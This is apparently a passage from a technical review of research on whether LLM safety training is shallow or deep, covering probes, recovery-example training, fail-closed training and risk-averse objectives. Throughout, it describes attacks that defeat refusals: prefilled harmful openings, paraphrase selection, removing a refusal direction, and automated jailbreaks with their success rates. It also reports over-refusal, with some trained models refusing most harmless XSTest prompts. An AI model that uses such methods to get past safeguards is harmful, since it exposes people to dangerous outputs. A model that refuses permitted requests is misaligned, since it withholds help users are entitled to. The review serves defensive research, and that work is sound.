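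Rewording a request can produce a harmful answer far more often than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request and picked the one with the highest estimated risk. With 100 samples, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Their selection method needs access to the model's parameters, so an ordinary user would have to try the paraphrases one by one.

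The number of harmful answers a large service gives depends on the average risk across all the requests it receives. Suppose it answers a billion prompts a day and one in 10,000 is a harmful request. If each of those 100,000 requests has a one in 5,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the service will give about 20 harmful answers a day. If 1% of them had a 10% chance instead, that 1% would add about 100 more. The provider would do better to fix the 1% before the rarer failures, and it could find nearly all of the 1% by sampling 100 answers to each request.

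The harm from 20 harmful answers a day would depend on what they contain. The StrongREJECT requests include asking for help with posting fake reviews of a rival bar and with poisoning a neighbor's dog, and the published counts weight both equally. Twenty more fake reviews would hardly be noticed among a billion answers. But one correct set of instructions for a weapon that could kill many people would be a disaster, even if the service took years to produce it, because the recipient could share it.

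## Evidence that safety training reaches further into the answer

When a model keeps writing a harmful answer, its network may still contain information that the answer is harmful. If safety training put that information there, the training changed more than the first few words of the answer. Zhang and colleagues based a defense called Any-Depth Alignment on this idea after finding that 25 tokens of harmful text stopped most models from refusing.

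### Bringing refusals back in the middle of an answer

In ordinary safety training, every refusal comes right after the markers that open the assistant's turn. Zhang and colleagues' defense relies on these markers. It interrupts a partly written answer, inserts the markers again, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens as if a new turn had begun. If those tokens contain a refusal, the defense stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and lets the original answer continue.

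A second version of the defense uses a linear probe and generates no text. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the inserted markers, computes a weighted sum of them, and flags the answer if the sum is high enough.

To test the defense deep into an answer, the researchers needed long harmful texts, which safety-trained models rarely write. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the beginnings of these answers and looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens:

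| Version | Refused or flagged, AdvBench | Refused or flagged, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned to refuse partway through an answer | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Markers inserted again | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Linear probe at the markers | 100% | 99.7% |

The tests also covered versions of Llama, Ministral, Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and Claude Sonnet 4. The probe caught nearly all the harmful answers in the open models, even after 2,500 tokens. Claude's activations aren't public, so the researchers could only insert the markers, and they did so indirectly by adding another assistant turn. Claude's refusal rate was then at least 90% at every depth tested. Without the added turn, it fell below 25% after 100 harmful tokens and to 15% or less at greater depths.

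Neither version interrupted harmless answers often. On seven standard benchmarks with Gemma, the probe wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of answers and the inserted markers at most 0.6%. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the rates were 0.4% for the probe and 6.2% for the markers.

A refusal after 500 tokens may come too late, because the answer could already have passed its harm horizon. A working system would check earlier and more often. The keyword search counted harmless rambling as a failure to refuse, so the unmodified model's near-zero refusal rates don't mean that every continuation was harmful.

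### A changed output distribution or unused knowledge?

The defense adds the turn markers to a harmful prefix, which moves the model to a point in its output distribution that rarely occurs in normal use. It does not lower the risk of harmful output after the prefix alone. This fits quite well with the view that safety training is shallow, because refusals are concentrated at the start of a turn and the defense creates another start.

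The model can still refuse at the second start after failing to refuse at the first. Under four automated jailbreak methods, Gemma-2-9B failed to refuse 76.5% of the time on average, but only 19.5% of the time with repeated insertions. By the second start, the context included the harmful answer as well as the disguised request, which probably made the harm easier to recognize.

The probe's near-perfect score is weaker evidence about training. Many classifiers can easily recognize hundreds of tokens of harmful instructions, and IBM's separate Granite Guardian model caught 99.6% of the AdvBench answers in the same test. The same jailbroken GPT model also wrote both the probe's harmful training examples and the test answers, so the probe may have partly learned that model's style. Style can't explain everything, because the probe also cut the jailbreak success rate on Gemma to 2%, and Gemma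 wrote those answers itself.

A larger gap is the lack of a base-model comparison, since pretraining may already have taught the network everything the probe detects. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on harmful answers, the probe still caught about 90% of the harmful prefills, so its high accuracy can't show how far safety training changed the output distribution.

Probes worked much better at the assistant markers than at the last word of the answer. This suggests an effect of later training, because pretraining alone gives no obvious reason for information about harm to collect at chat markers.

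That signal might reflect a judgment that the text is harmful or a plan to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried to separate the two in 15 open models, using activations from before the answer began. They looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. If both models' signals came from the same judgment of the prompt, the signals couldn't predict both models' decisions.

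At the last marker before the reply, each model's signal tended to match its decision on whether to refuse. A monitor using this signal caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, but part of that gain came from refusals that a keyword search had missed. At the end of the user's request, the signal was largely independent of the decision to refuse, but it worked poorly on reworded prompts. A classifier that only counted and weighted words also ranked harmfulness better than the published monitor designed for that position.

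The probe in Any-Depth Alignment may therefore partly detect whether the model would refuse if a turn began at that point. It must also detect something else, because with Ministral-8B, 60% of the AdvBench jailbreaks still succeeded with inserted markers, but only 2% did with the probe. The activations contained information about harm that did not lead the model to refuse, even when the markers began a new turn.

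*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training changes more than the refusal. The researchers identified parameters that helped a model write harmful answers but mattered little for harmless tasks, and set them to zero. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers after a prefill, and the model often returned to refusing. When the researchers had also disabled its refusals, it often wrote incoherent text.

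The researchers tried the same operation on pretrained models, where it did more damage to other abilities for the same reduction in harm. The parts of a model that produce harmful answers seem to be more separate from the rest after safety training. Across a series of intermediate versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B, this separation grew gradually and became clearest after preference training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the separation largely disappeared once the researchers disabled refusals.

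This change extends beyond the opening words, but it has little effect on the output until someone removes the parameters. The comparison also can't fully distinguish the effects of safety training from those of additional training in general. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a partial control that had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed no such separation with refusals disabled.

### Whether the training method matters

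The OLMo result suggests that different kinds of training organize refusal differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers with written safety reasoning, and ORPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) on three base models. Each cell below gives the rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests, most of which use jailbreaks, followed by the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

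| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

The researchers then swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts of each network controlled refusal. They distinguished attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, from feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. In Llama, one attention head dominated after supervised fine-tuning, one feed-forward block dominated after training with reasoning, and the effect was spread over several blocks after ORPO. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO but unevenly after training with reasoning. Qwen relied mainly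 on feed-forward blocks under all three methods.

The training method therefore affects how concentrated the refusal mechanism is, but the effect depends on the base model. ORPO also needed pairs of answers and used a different set of prompts, so the objective was not the only difference. The measurements were also somewhat unstable. Between two runs of the same Gemma model, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

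A refusal mechanism spread across a network's layers doesn't necessarily protect the later tokens of an answer. The whole network runs at every token, so a model could use hundreds of components to choose its first word and none of them to stop a harmful answer later. The researchers measured refusal in response to prompts, but didn't test whether it persists as a harmful answer gets longer. Their results show that refusal can be less fragile than a single switch, but not how many tokens into an answer it extends.

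### Writing an assessment first

A model trained to reason in writing no longer has to decide whether to refuse in its first words. In ShallowDefend, models assess the request and write a decision before they reply. Ma and colleagues found that the divergence spread over the assessment, but they measured it along replies that the original model had written without this format, so the text contained no assessment or decision. The "decision" position on their curve is where a decision usually falls in the trained model's own answers.

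Their experiments with altered text are more informative. The researchers forced the model to decide to refuse, then prefilled the beginning of a harmful reply. Before the safety training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the protection. After training, Llama-3.1-8B stayed much safer with short prefills, and its safety declined gradually as they got longer. Qwen3-8B improved only slightly, and with longer prefills it was about as unsafe as before. Training thus extended the protection much further into Llama's replies but hardly any further into Qwen's. It also changed more than the decisions the models wrote, since every trained model, including the Qwen ones, still replied far more safely than its untrained counterpart when the researchers forced a decision to comply.

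Training without the decision line in the answer format reduced safety far more than training without the assessment. In 1,248 answers to direct AdvBench requests, sampled at various temperatures and cutoffs, each trained model wrote a decision to comply at most 0.2% of the time. The untrained Llama decided to comply in only a few samples, and about two-thirds of those replies were harmful.

### Do reasoning models decide later?

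Reasoning models can write hundreds of tokens before they answer, but *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that their safety decision often doesn't depend on those tokens. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, while the word at that position predicted almost nothing.

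After the first 20% of a reasoning trace, answers sampled from the same partial trace usually agreed on whether to refuse. Some traces moved between arguments for refusing and for complying, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts in any test. It made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and the other three models comply more, but made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

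Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the trace had more influence on the answer. They sampled five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace. In all four of their models, answers from the same trace agreed more than answers from different traces for the same prompt. They then picked 32 prompts per model for which the trace largely determined the outcome, and resampled the rest of the response after each sentence.

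In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one sentence was often enough to settle whether the model complied. For one request, an opening that treated the task as the model's own led to a compliance score of 0.98 out of 1, while a similar opening that described someone else asking led to a score of 0. The outcome settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. The distilled model's developers documented no safety training for it. This difference in training may explain the contrast, but a comparison of two models can't establish the cause.

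The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 prompts, always answers another 45, and refuses or answers the other ten depending on the trace it happens to write. A probe given only the prompt could still predict the model's behavior 95% of the time. Ri and colleagues pooled easy and difficult prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the traces made a difference.

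Other evidence is also mixed. *AdvChain* (2025) describes a "snowball effect", in which a small early error in the reasoning grows until the answer is unsafe, and attributes it to training only on ideal reasoning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that models trained on two sets of safety reasoning, STAR-1 and SafeChain, diverged little from the base model, or less and less, as the trace went on. The paper's own training method kept the divergence higher.

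Behavior can change greatly even when the divergence is weak. In tests by Ri and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 cut compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 41.0%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the unsafe answers that survive training with safety reasoning have internal representations closer to the base model's than safe answers do. A method based on this finding samples several answers and selects one, and it improved safety consistently across 42 model configurations. Training can apparently change most of a model's reasoning while a minority of its answers still follow the base model's pattern.

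A reasoning model can also lose its tendency to refuse just before it answers. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it throughout the models' reasoning. In several poorly protected models, the refusal score stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-protected models showed little or no drop. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, cut attack success rates below 10%.

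The probe was trained on harmful requests that models refused and ordinary conversations that they answered, so a high score might reflect a harmful topic more than an intention to refuse. The intervention on the attention heads is stronger evidence because it shows that these models could refuse after the same reasoning, and that a small part of the network was preventing refusal.

### Telling "shallow" from "deep but not expressed"

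If a safety-trained model continues harmful text as readily as its base model, its output after that text has not become safer, whatever its activations contain. Training may still have left a change inside the network that a small intervention could bring out. For the same harmful beginnings, the possibilities predict different results:

| Measurement | Shallow | Deep but not expressed | Deep and expressed |
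|---|---|---|---|
| Risk after a harmful start | Close to the base model's | Close to the base model's | Much lower |
| Internal signal of harm | No stronger than before safety training | Stronger, or better connected to refusal | Stronger, or better connected to refusal |
| Effect of an intervention that uses the signal | About the same as before safety training | Much larger than before safety training | Small, because little risk remains |

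A base model is an awkward control for Any-Depth Alignment, because it may never have learned what the assistant markers mean. A better control would be a copy of the base model trained only on harmless conversations, so that it learned the chat format without being trained to refuse. If inserting the markers restored refusals about as well in that copy as in the safety-trained model, the effect would come from pretraining and chat training.

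The probe's harmful and harmless test answers should share a topic, length and author, so that the probe can't separate them by any of these. For reasoning models, the harmful start should also include the reasoning trace. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses a suitable test, which inserts fluent but flawed reasoning and then judges the final response.

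Orgad and colleagues come closest to the comparison in the table, because they made the same intervention in pretrained and safety-trained models and measured harmful answers after a prefill. Their results favor the view that safety training makes a deep change that is not expressed, at least in the models they tested. A company that runs its own model can use such a change by running a probe and stopping the answer when the probe raises a flag. Zhang and colleagues' probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check. People who download an open model can run it without the probe.

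## Training a model to recover from a harmful start

A model that could stop its own harmful answers would not need a probe. To learn this, it needs training examples that begin with partial harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. People don't naturally write such examples, so Qi and colleagues made synthetic ones.

### How recovery examples work

Each example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $a$ and a refusal $r$. The researchers cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens, often in the middle of a sentence, and put the refusal directly after it. The model then learns to predict the refusal from the request and the cut-off text:

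$$L(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a,r)\sim D_H,\;k}\big[\log P_\theta(r\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_k)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[\log P_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

The loss covers only the refusal, not the harmful text before it, so the model doesn't learn to write harmful beginnings. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The other term, which has 80% of the weight ($\alpha=0.2$), trains the model to keep its original answers to harmless instructions.

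The harmful set $D_H$ had only 256 examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of it wrote the harmful answers. Meta has not published its safety training pipeline, so the researchers couldn't add the examples to it. Instead, they trained the finished chat model for about 160 more parameter updates.

### What the examples changed

The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

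| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Automated search for adversarial text, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated search for adversarial text, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

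The test requests were new to the model, and a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the prefilled text, so the model had learned to do more than recognize the style of its training examples. But all four prefill lengths were within the range of 1 to 100 tokens covered in training.

The results for varied decoding settings are the most relevant to rare answers, because a model that can recover is less likely to continue an unusual opening into a harmful answer. Half the safety examples were ordinary refusals, however, and these may account for some of the improvement by making compliant openings rarer.

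However, training on ordinary refusals can't explain the prefill results. Lyu and colleagues trained the same chat model on the same 256 requests with refusals only at the start of the answer. After 25 prefilled tokens, this model failed to refuse 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a copy trained to refuse after a harmful start.

The training hardly changed the model's general abilities. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Its score went from 46.3 to 46.6 on a test of general knowledge, from 25.5 to 25.2 on grade-school mathematics and from 11.7 to 11.5 on programming.

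The training gave little protection against people who can retrain the model. Qi and colleagues found that the model lost somewhat less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still made it unsafe. New examples can teach the model to continue a harmful answer, even after recovery examples have taught it to stop.

### A penalty for failing to recover

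Young proposes a way to build recovery into the training objective. It adds a penalty to the usual terms for harm and KL divergence:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(1-P_\theta(y_t\in S\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)\right].$$

$S$ is a set of recovery tokens such as "Sorry", and $Q$ is a distribution of harmful beginnings that come from outside the model. The penalty is large when the model gives recovery tokens little probability. $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later positions count less.

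For positions past the harm horizon, Young derives the best possible response to this penalty. If the base model writes a recovery token with probability $p_0$, the optimal probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{t-1}.$$

The penalty therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of writing a recovery token, or odds of 1 to 99. A penalty of 5 multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises the chance to 60%. The table shows how this changes along the answer with a discount of 0.99 per token.

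| Token position | 1 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance of 1% | 60% | 34% | 18% | 6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Base chance of 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

A discount that looks negligible removes most of the effect within 100 tokens. The 6% is the chance at a single position, though, and the overall chance of recovery grows with each new token. From token 100 to token 119, the model would have about a 65% chance of writing at least one recovery token, compared with 18% for the base model. Without the discount, the chance stays at 60% at every position, but each position then adds about 2.1 to the KL divergence along harmful text. Young expects such a deep change to reduce the model's fluency or knowledge somewhat.

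The formula gives the penalty and the KL divergence the same weight after every beginning, but the objective weights the penalty by how often $Q$ supplies that beginning and the KL divergence by how often the model writes it. If $Q$ often supplies a harmful beginning that the model almost never writes, changing what follows adds almost nothing to the KL term, and the optimal chance of recovery is much higher than the table suggests. Deep recovery may therefore add less to the KL term than the formula implies, provided that training can find it.

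Guaranteeing recovery past the harm horizon is also odd, because by definition nothing the model adds there can change the harm score. Recovery is useful before the horizon, where the ordinary harm term also favors it, so the formula probably underestimates the optimal chance of recovery.

A more practical problem is that a model can apologize and still give a harmful answer. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I" and "Sorry", so a model that wrote "Sorry, I skipped a step" and continued the instructions would satisfy the penalty. Recovery examples are better here because they train the model on the whole refusal. The penalty could use the risk after a prefix instead of a list of tokens, but training would then have to sample and judge complete answers from every harmful beginning.

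### Recovering in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues showed that the same text can also do damage after a refusal has begun, and designed their training for that case. For a harmful request, they make 32 partial answers, each by cutting off the refusal at a random position and adding the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer.

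The method trains on the worst of the 32 partial answers. To find it, the researchers take the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the next part of the harmful answer, and subtract the same average for the most likely of four standard refusal openings. The worst partial answer is the one with the largest difference, and the model learns to follow it with the refusal. The researchers repeat the search at each step, so the training examples change as the model improves. Harmless instructions make up half of each batch to preserve the model's other behavior.

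The researchers trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and another on refusals that follow a 50-token harmful start. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

| Training | Harmful start, 25 tokens | 50 | 100 | Harmful text inside a refusal, 25 tokens | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% | 9.0% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
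| Worst of 32 positions | 6.5% | 11.0% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that training on harmful starts transfers poorly to harmful text inserted inside a refusal. That seems too harsh, since this training cut the failure rate on such insertions from about 80% to between 18% and 34%. Their own method did much better, and it still worked well when the inserted text was twice as long as in training. They don't compare it with training on one randomly chosen position, so the improvement may come mostly from varying the position and only partly from searching for the worst one.

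Neither method carries over well to longer harmful starts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained on 50-token starts failed to refuse in 4.2% of cases after 50 tokens, 20.6% after 75 and 29.0% after 100. The model trained on the worst position failed in 4.2%, 10.9% and 23.1% of cases at the same lengths. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma model refused only about half the time after 500 tokens. Qi and colleagues varied the length of the training starts up to 100 tokens, which should make the decline begin at longer starts but gives no reason to expect it to disappear.

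All these failure rates come from searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, not from a harm judge, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than any single rate.

Lyu and colleagues also tested their model against four automated jailbreak methods, using harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and its standard evaluation. The success rate of the strongest method fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and none of the others exceeded 1%. The training had not covered these attacks, which change the prompt, but it still helped against them.

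### Moving the later tokens away from the base model

The decoding penalty that Bach and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B requires running both the base model and the safety-trained model for every answer, so they also developed a training method with the same aim.

At each position in a harmful answer, the method finds the 100 tokens whose raw scores in the base model exceed those in the safety-trained model by the most. It penalizes the squares of the new model's scores for these tokens, which pushes the scores toward zero. The new model also learns to imitate an artificial teacher with scores

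$$u_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,u_{\text{safe}} - 0.2\,u_{\text{base}}.$$

The teacher exaggerates the difference between the two models by 20%. Where safety training barely changed the later tokens, this has little effect, and the method depends more on the penalty. Unlike recovery examples, the method doesn't give the model a refusal to copy.

The researchers trained on the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers, plus 5,000 math problems to preserve other abilities. They then tested four models on 384 AdvBench requests, each followed by a compliant opening, and had people rate the answers.

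| Model | Harmful before | Harmful after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 48% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 83% |

The headline reductions of 48% to 98% come from this test. The 98% reduction was in the model that was already the safest, and training it on recovery examples worked nearly as well, leaving 0.8% of its answers harmful. The results for newer models are more useful but don't include a comparison with recovery examples. After training, 196 of Qwen-3-8B's 321 safe answers included explicit reasoning about safety, so the model often did more than break off with a stock phrase.

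The same paper's figure of 44.5% harmful answers after a prefill, which seems to contradict most of these results, comes from a separate experiment on repairing a model. The researchers first damaged a safety-trained model by fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions, then applied their method. Before the damage, 47.4% of the model's answers after a prefill were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same rate (47.5%) after four prefilled tokens in their decoding experiment, so this test probably used the same model and the same short prefill.

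The repair therefore brought the model back to about where it started, whereas the headline results show a large improvement on intact models. The repair was still worthwhile, because other methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning left the rate at 69% to 73%. Bach and colleagues describe it as restoring deep alignment, but the original model wasn't deeply aligned, since it failed almost half the time after a few tokens. On direct requests, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers only 1.0% of the time, much like the imaginary Model A.

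The method trains on positions throughout a harmful answer, so it could in principle work deeper into an answer than training on recovery examples of a fixed length. The tests don't establish this, because their prefills were only compliant openings, not hundreds of tokens of harmful instructions.

### Several independent ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, started from a weakness in the way many chat models refuse requests. A model's activations at a given position are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and in these models a single direction in that space largely controls refusal. When the researchers removed that direction from Llama-3-8B's activations, the model answered more than 90% of harmful requests.

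Their method tries to give the model spare mechanisms for refusing, so that it still refuses when one fails. Engineers call such a system fail-closed. In each of ten training rounds, the researchers find a direction that controls refusal and remove it from the activations, along with all the directions from earlier rounds. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, which forces it to develop another way to refuse. A KL penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

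None of the training examples contained a harmful beginning, so a prefill tests whether the method generalizes beyond them. Across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate varied widely between models. Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers at most 5.5% of the time, but Llama-3-8B still did so 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, which accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points in the average.

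After the training, Llama-3-8B was also the model that best resisted jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average across six methods. Removing all ten directions at once raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. A model can therefore have many independent ways to refuse a request and still continue a harmful answer that has already begun. Coalson and Hong acknowledge that some models may also need explicit training on prefills.

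The method did better on a test of rare failures, in which the researchers tried up to 7,200 randomly altered versions of each request. The original Llama-2-7B gave at least one harmful answer to 98% of the requests. Recovery examples reduced that share to 58%, and fail-closed training reduced it to 14%. For Gemma-2-2B, both methods reduced it from 82% to 12%. Recovery examples can therefore leave a considerable tail of harmful answers even where they work very well against prefills.

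### The cost in harmless requests

A model that learns to refuse at any point in an answer may also refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong measured this for recovery examples and their own method, using 50 of the harmless XSTest prompts. The table also gives the average success rate of the six jailbreak methods.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered: original | Recovery examples | Fail-closed | Jailbreak success: original | Recovery examples | Fail-closed |
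|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 30% | 46% | 14.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 26% | 92% | 10.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 40% | 88% | 40.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 76% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 98% | 96% | 28.5% | 9.0% | 1.1% |

After training on recovery examples, Llama-3-8B refused about three-quarters of these harmless prompts. It still answered 96.8% of ordinary instructions, so the damage was mostly limited to requests that resemble harmful ones. Qi and colleagues had found Llama-2-7B almost unchanged in general ability, but their tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming could hardly have revealed this problem, because few such questions sound dangerous.

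Training on recovery examples doesn't always make a model refuse more harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-14B became safer and answered slightly more of them, although the four-point increase is only two answers out of 50. Gemma-2-9B still answered all the harmless prompts, but its jailbreak rate barely fell, which suggests that the training had little effect on it.

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Bach and colleagues report such a test. Bach and colleagues found changes of at most 1.2 points on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which is reassuring about general ability but is weak evidence about refusals. Lyu and colleagues' method gives safety examples half the weight in the loss, compared with a fifth in the original recovery training, so it might well cause at least as many needless refusals.

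Fail-closed training had an advantage in this comparison because its data included 200 other XSTest prompts with helpful answers. Qi and colleagues used general instructions as their harmless data, so the model got little practice at telling dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous. Adding the same 200 prompts to the recovery training would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

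## Training objectives that target unlikely harmful answers

Training on recovery examples lowers the risk of a harmful answer after a harmful beginning that researchers supply. A more general approach is to list all the conditions under which a model's answers should be safe and train the model to reduce harm across all of them.

### One objective for all conditions

A condition consists of a prompt $x$, a prefix $z$ with which the answer begins, and a decoding setting $c$, such as a temperature with or without top-p. The prefix can be empty. Let $R^c_\theta(x\mid z)$ be the risk after that prefix when a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the rest under setting $c$. The average risk is then

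$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R^{c}_\theta(x\mid z)\big].$$

The developer chooses the distributions $D$, $C$ and $Q$. A model that refused every request would do very well on $J$, so training also needs a term for helpfulness or a KL penalty. If $C$ contains only temperature 1 and $Q$ only the empty prefix, $J$ is the average query risk, which the harm term in ordinary RLHF measures.

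The mix of conditions can change which model scores higher. Model A scores better than Model B when no cases begin with a compliant prefill, but worse once more than about 1% of them do.

Temperature affects how much the model can learn about rare starts. Raising it to 2 makes Model A's compliant start more common, so the gradient on that token's raw score is about 15 times as large (0.013 instead of 0.0009). But the model learns little about real harm from the incoherent text produced at high temperatures. Top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes the compliant start, so training on those samples can't directly reduce its probability.

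The average risk can be low even when a few conditions have a very high risk. A developer could minimize the worst-case risk instead, but if $Q$ includes a harmful prefix that extends past the harm horizon, the worst-case risk is 1 for every model and training can't lower it. Even with better-chosen prefixes, the training signal comes only from the single worst condition. Lyu and colleagues use a practical version of this approach by searching for the worst of 32 positions.

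Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, lies between the average and the worst case. It is the mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For a score $Z$ where higher is better, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

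Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and only scores below it contribute to the expectation. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 1,000 has a risk of 0.5 and the rest have none, the mean risk of the worst 1% of prompts is 0.05, which is between the overall mean of 0.0005 and the maximum of 0.5.

CVaR has less effect when the cases are different answers to one prompt. If every answer is either harmful or harmless and the query risk $r$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers contains all the harmful ones, and its mean harm is $r/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ this is ten times the query risk, so training pushes in the same direction as before, but harder relative to the other terms. If $r$ is above $\alpha$, the worst fraction is entirely harmful, and small reductions in $r$ don't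 change CVaR. CVaR over answers therefore makes a real difference only when harm is scored on a graded scale, because it then ignores improvements to answers that are already good.

### Why sampled training loses its grip on the tail

RLHF estimates risk from the answers it samples. If a prompt has a query risk of 0.001, a batch of 16 answers contains a harmful one only 1.6% of the time. Some reinforcement learning methods score each answer relative to the others in its batch, so if all 16 are refusals with the same score, the model learns nothing from them. The risk estimates are right on average, but with 16 answers their standard error is about eight times the risk itself.

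More samples would reduce the noise, but the gradient itself also shrinks as the risk falls. To see this, suppose a single raw score $u$ determines whether the answer is harmful, so that $R=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Then

$$\frac{dR}{du}=R(1-R),\qquad \frac{d\log R}{du}=1-R.$$

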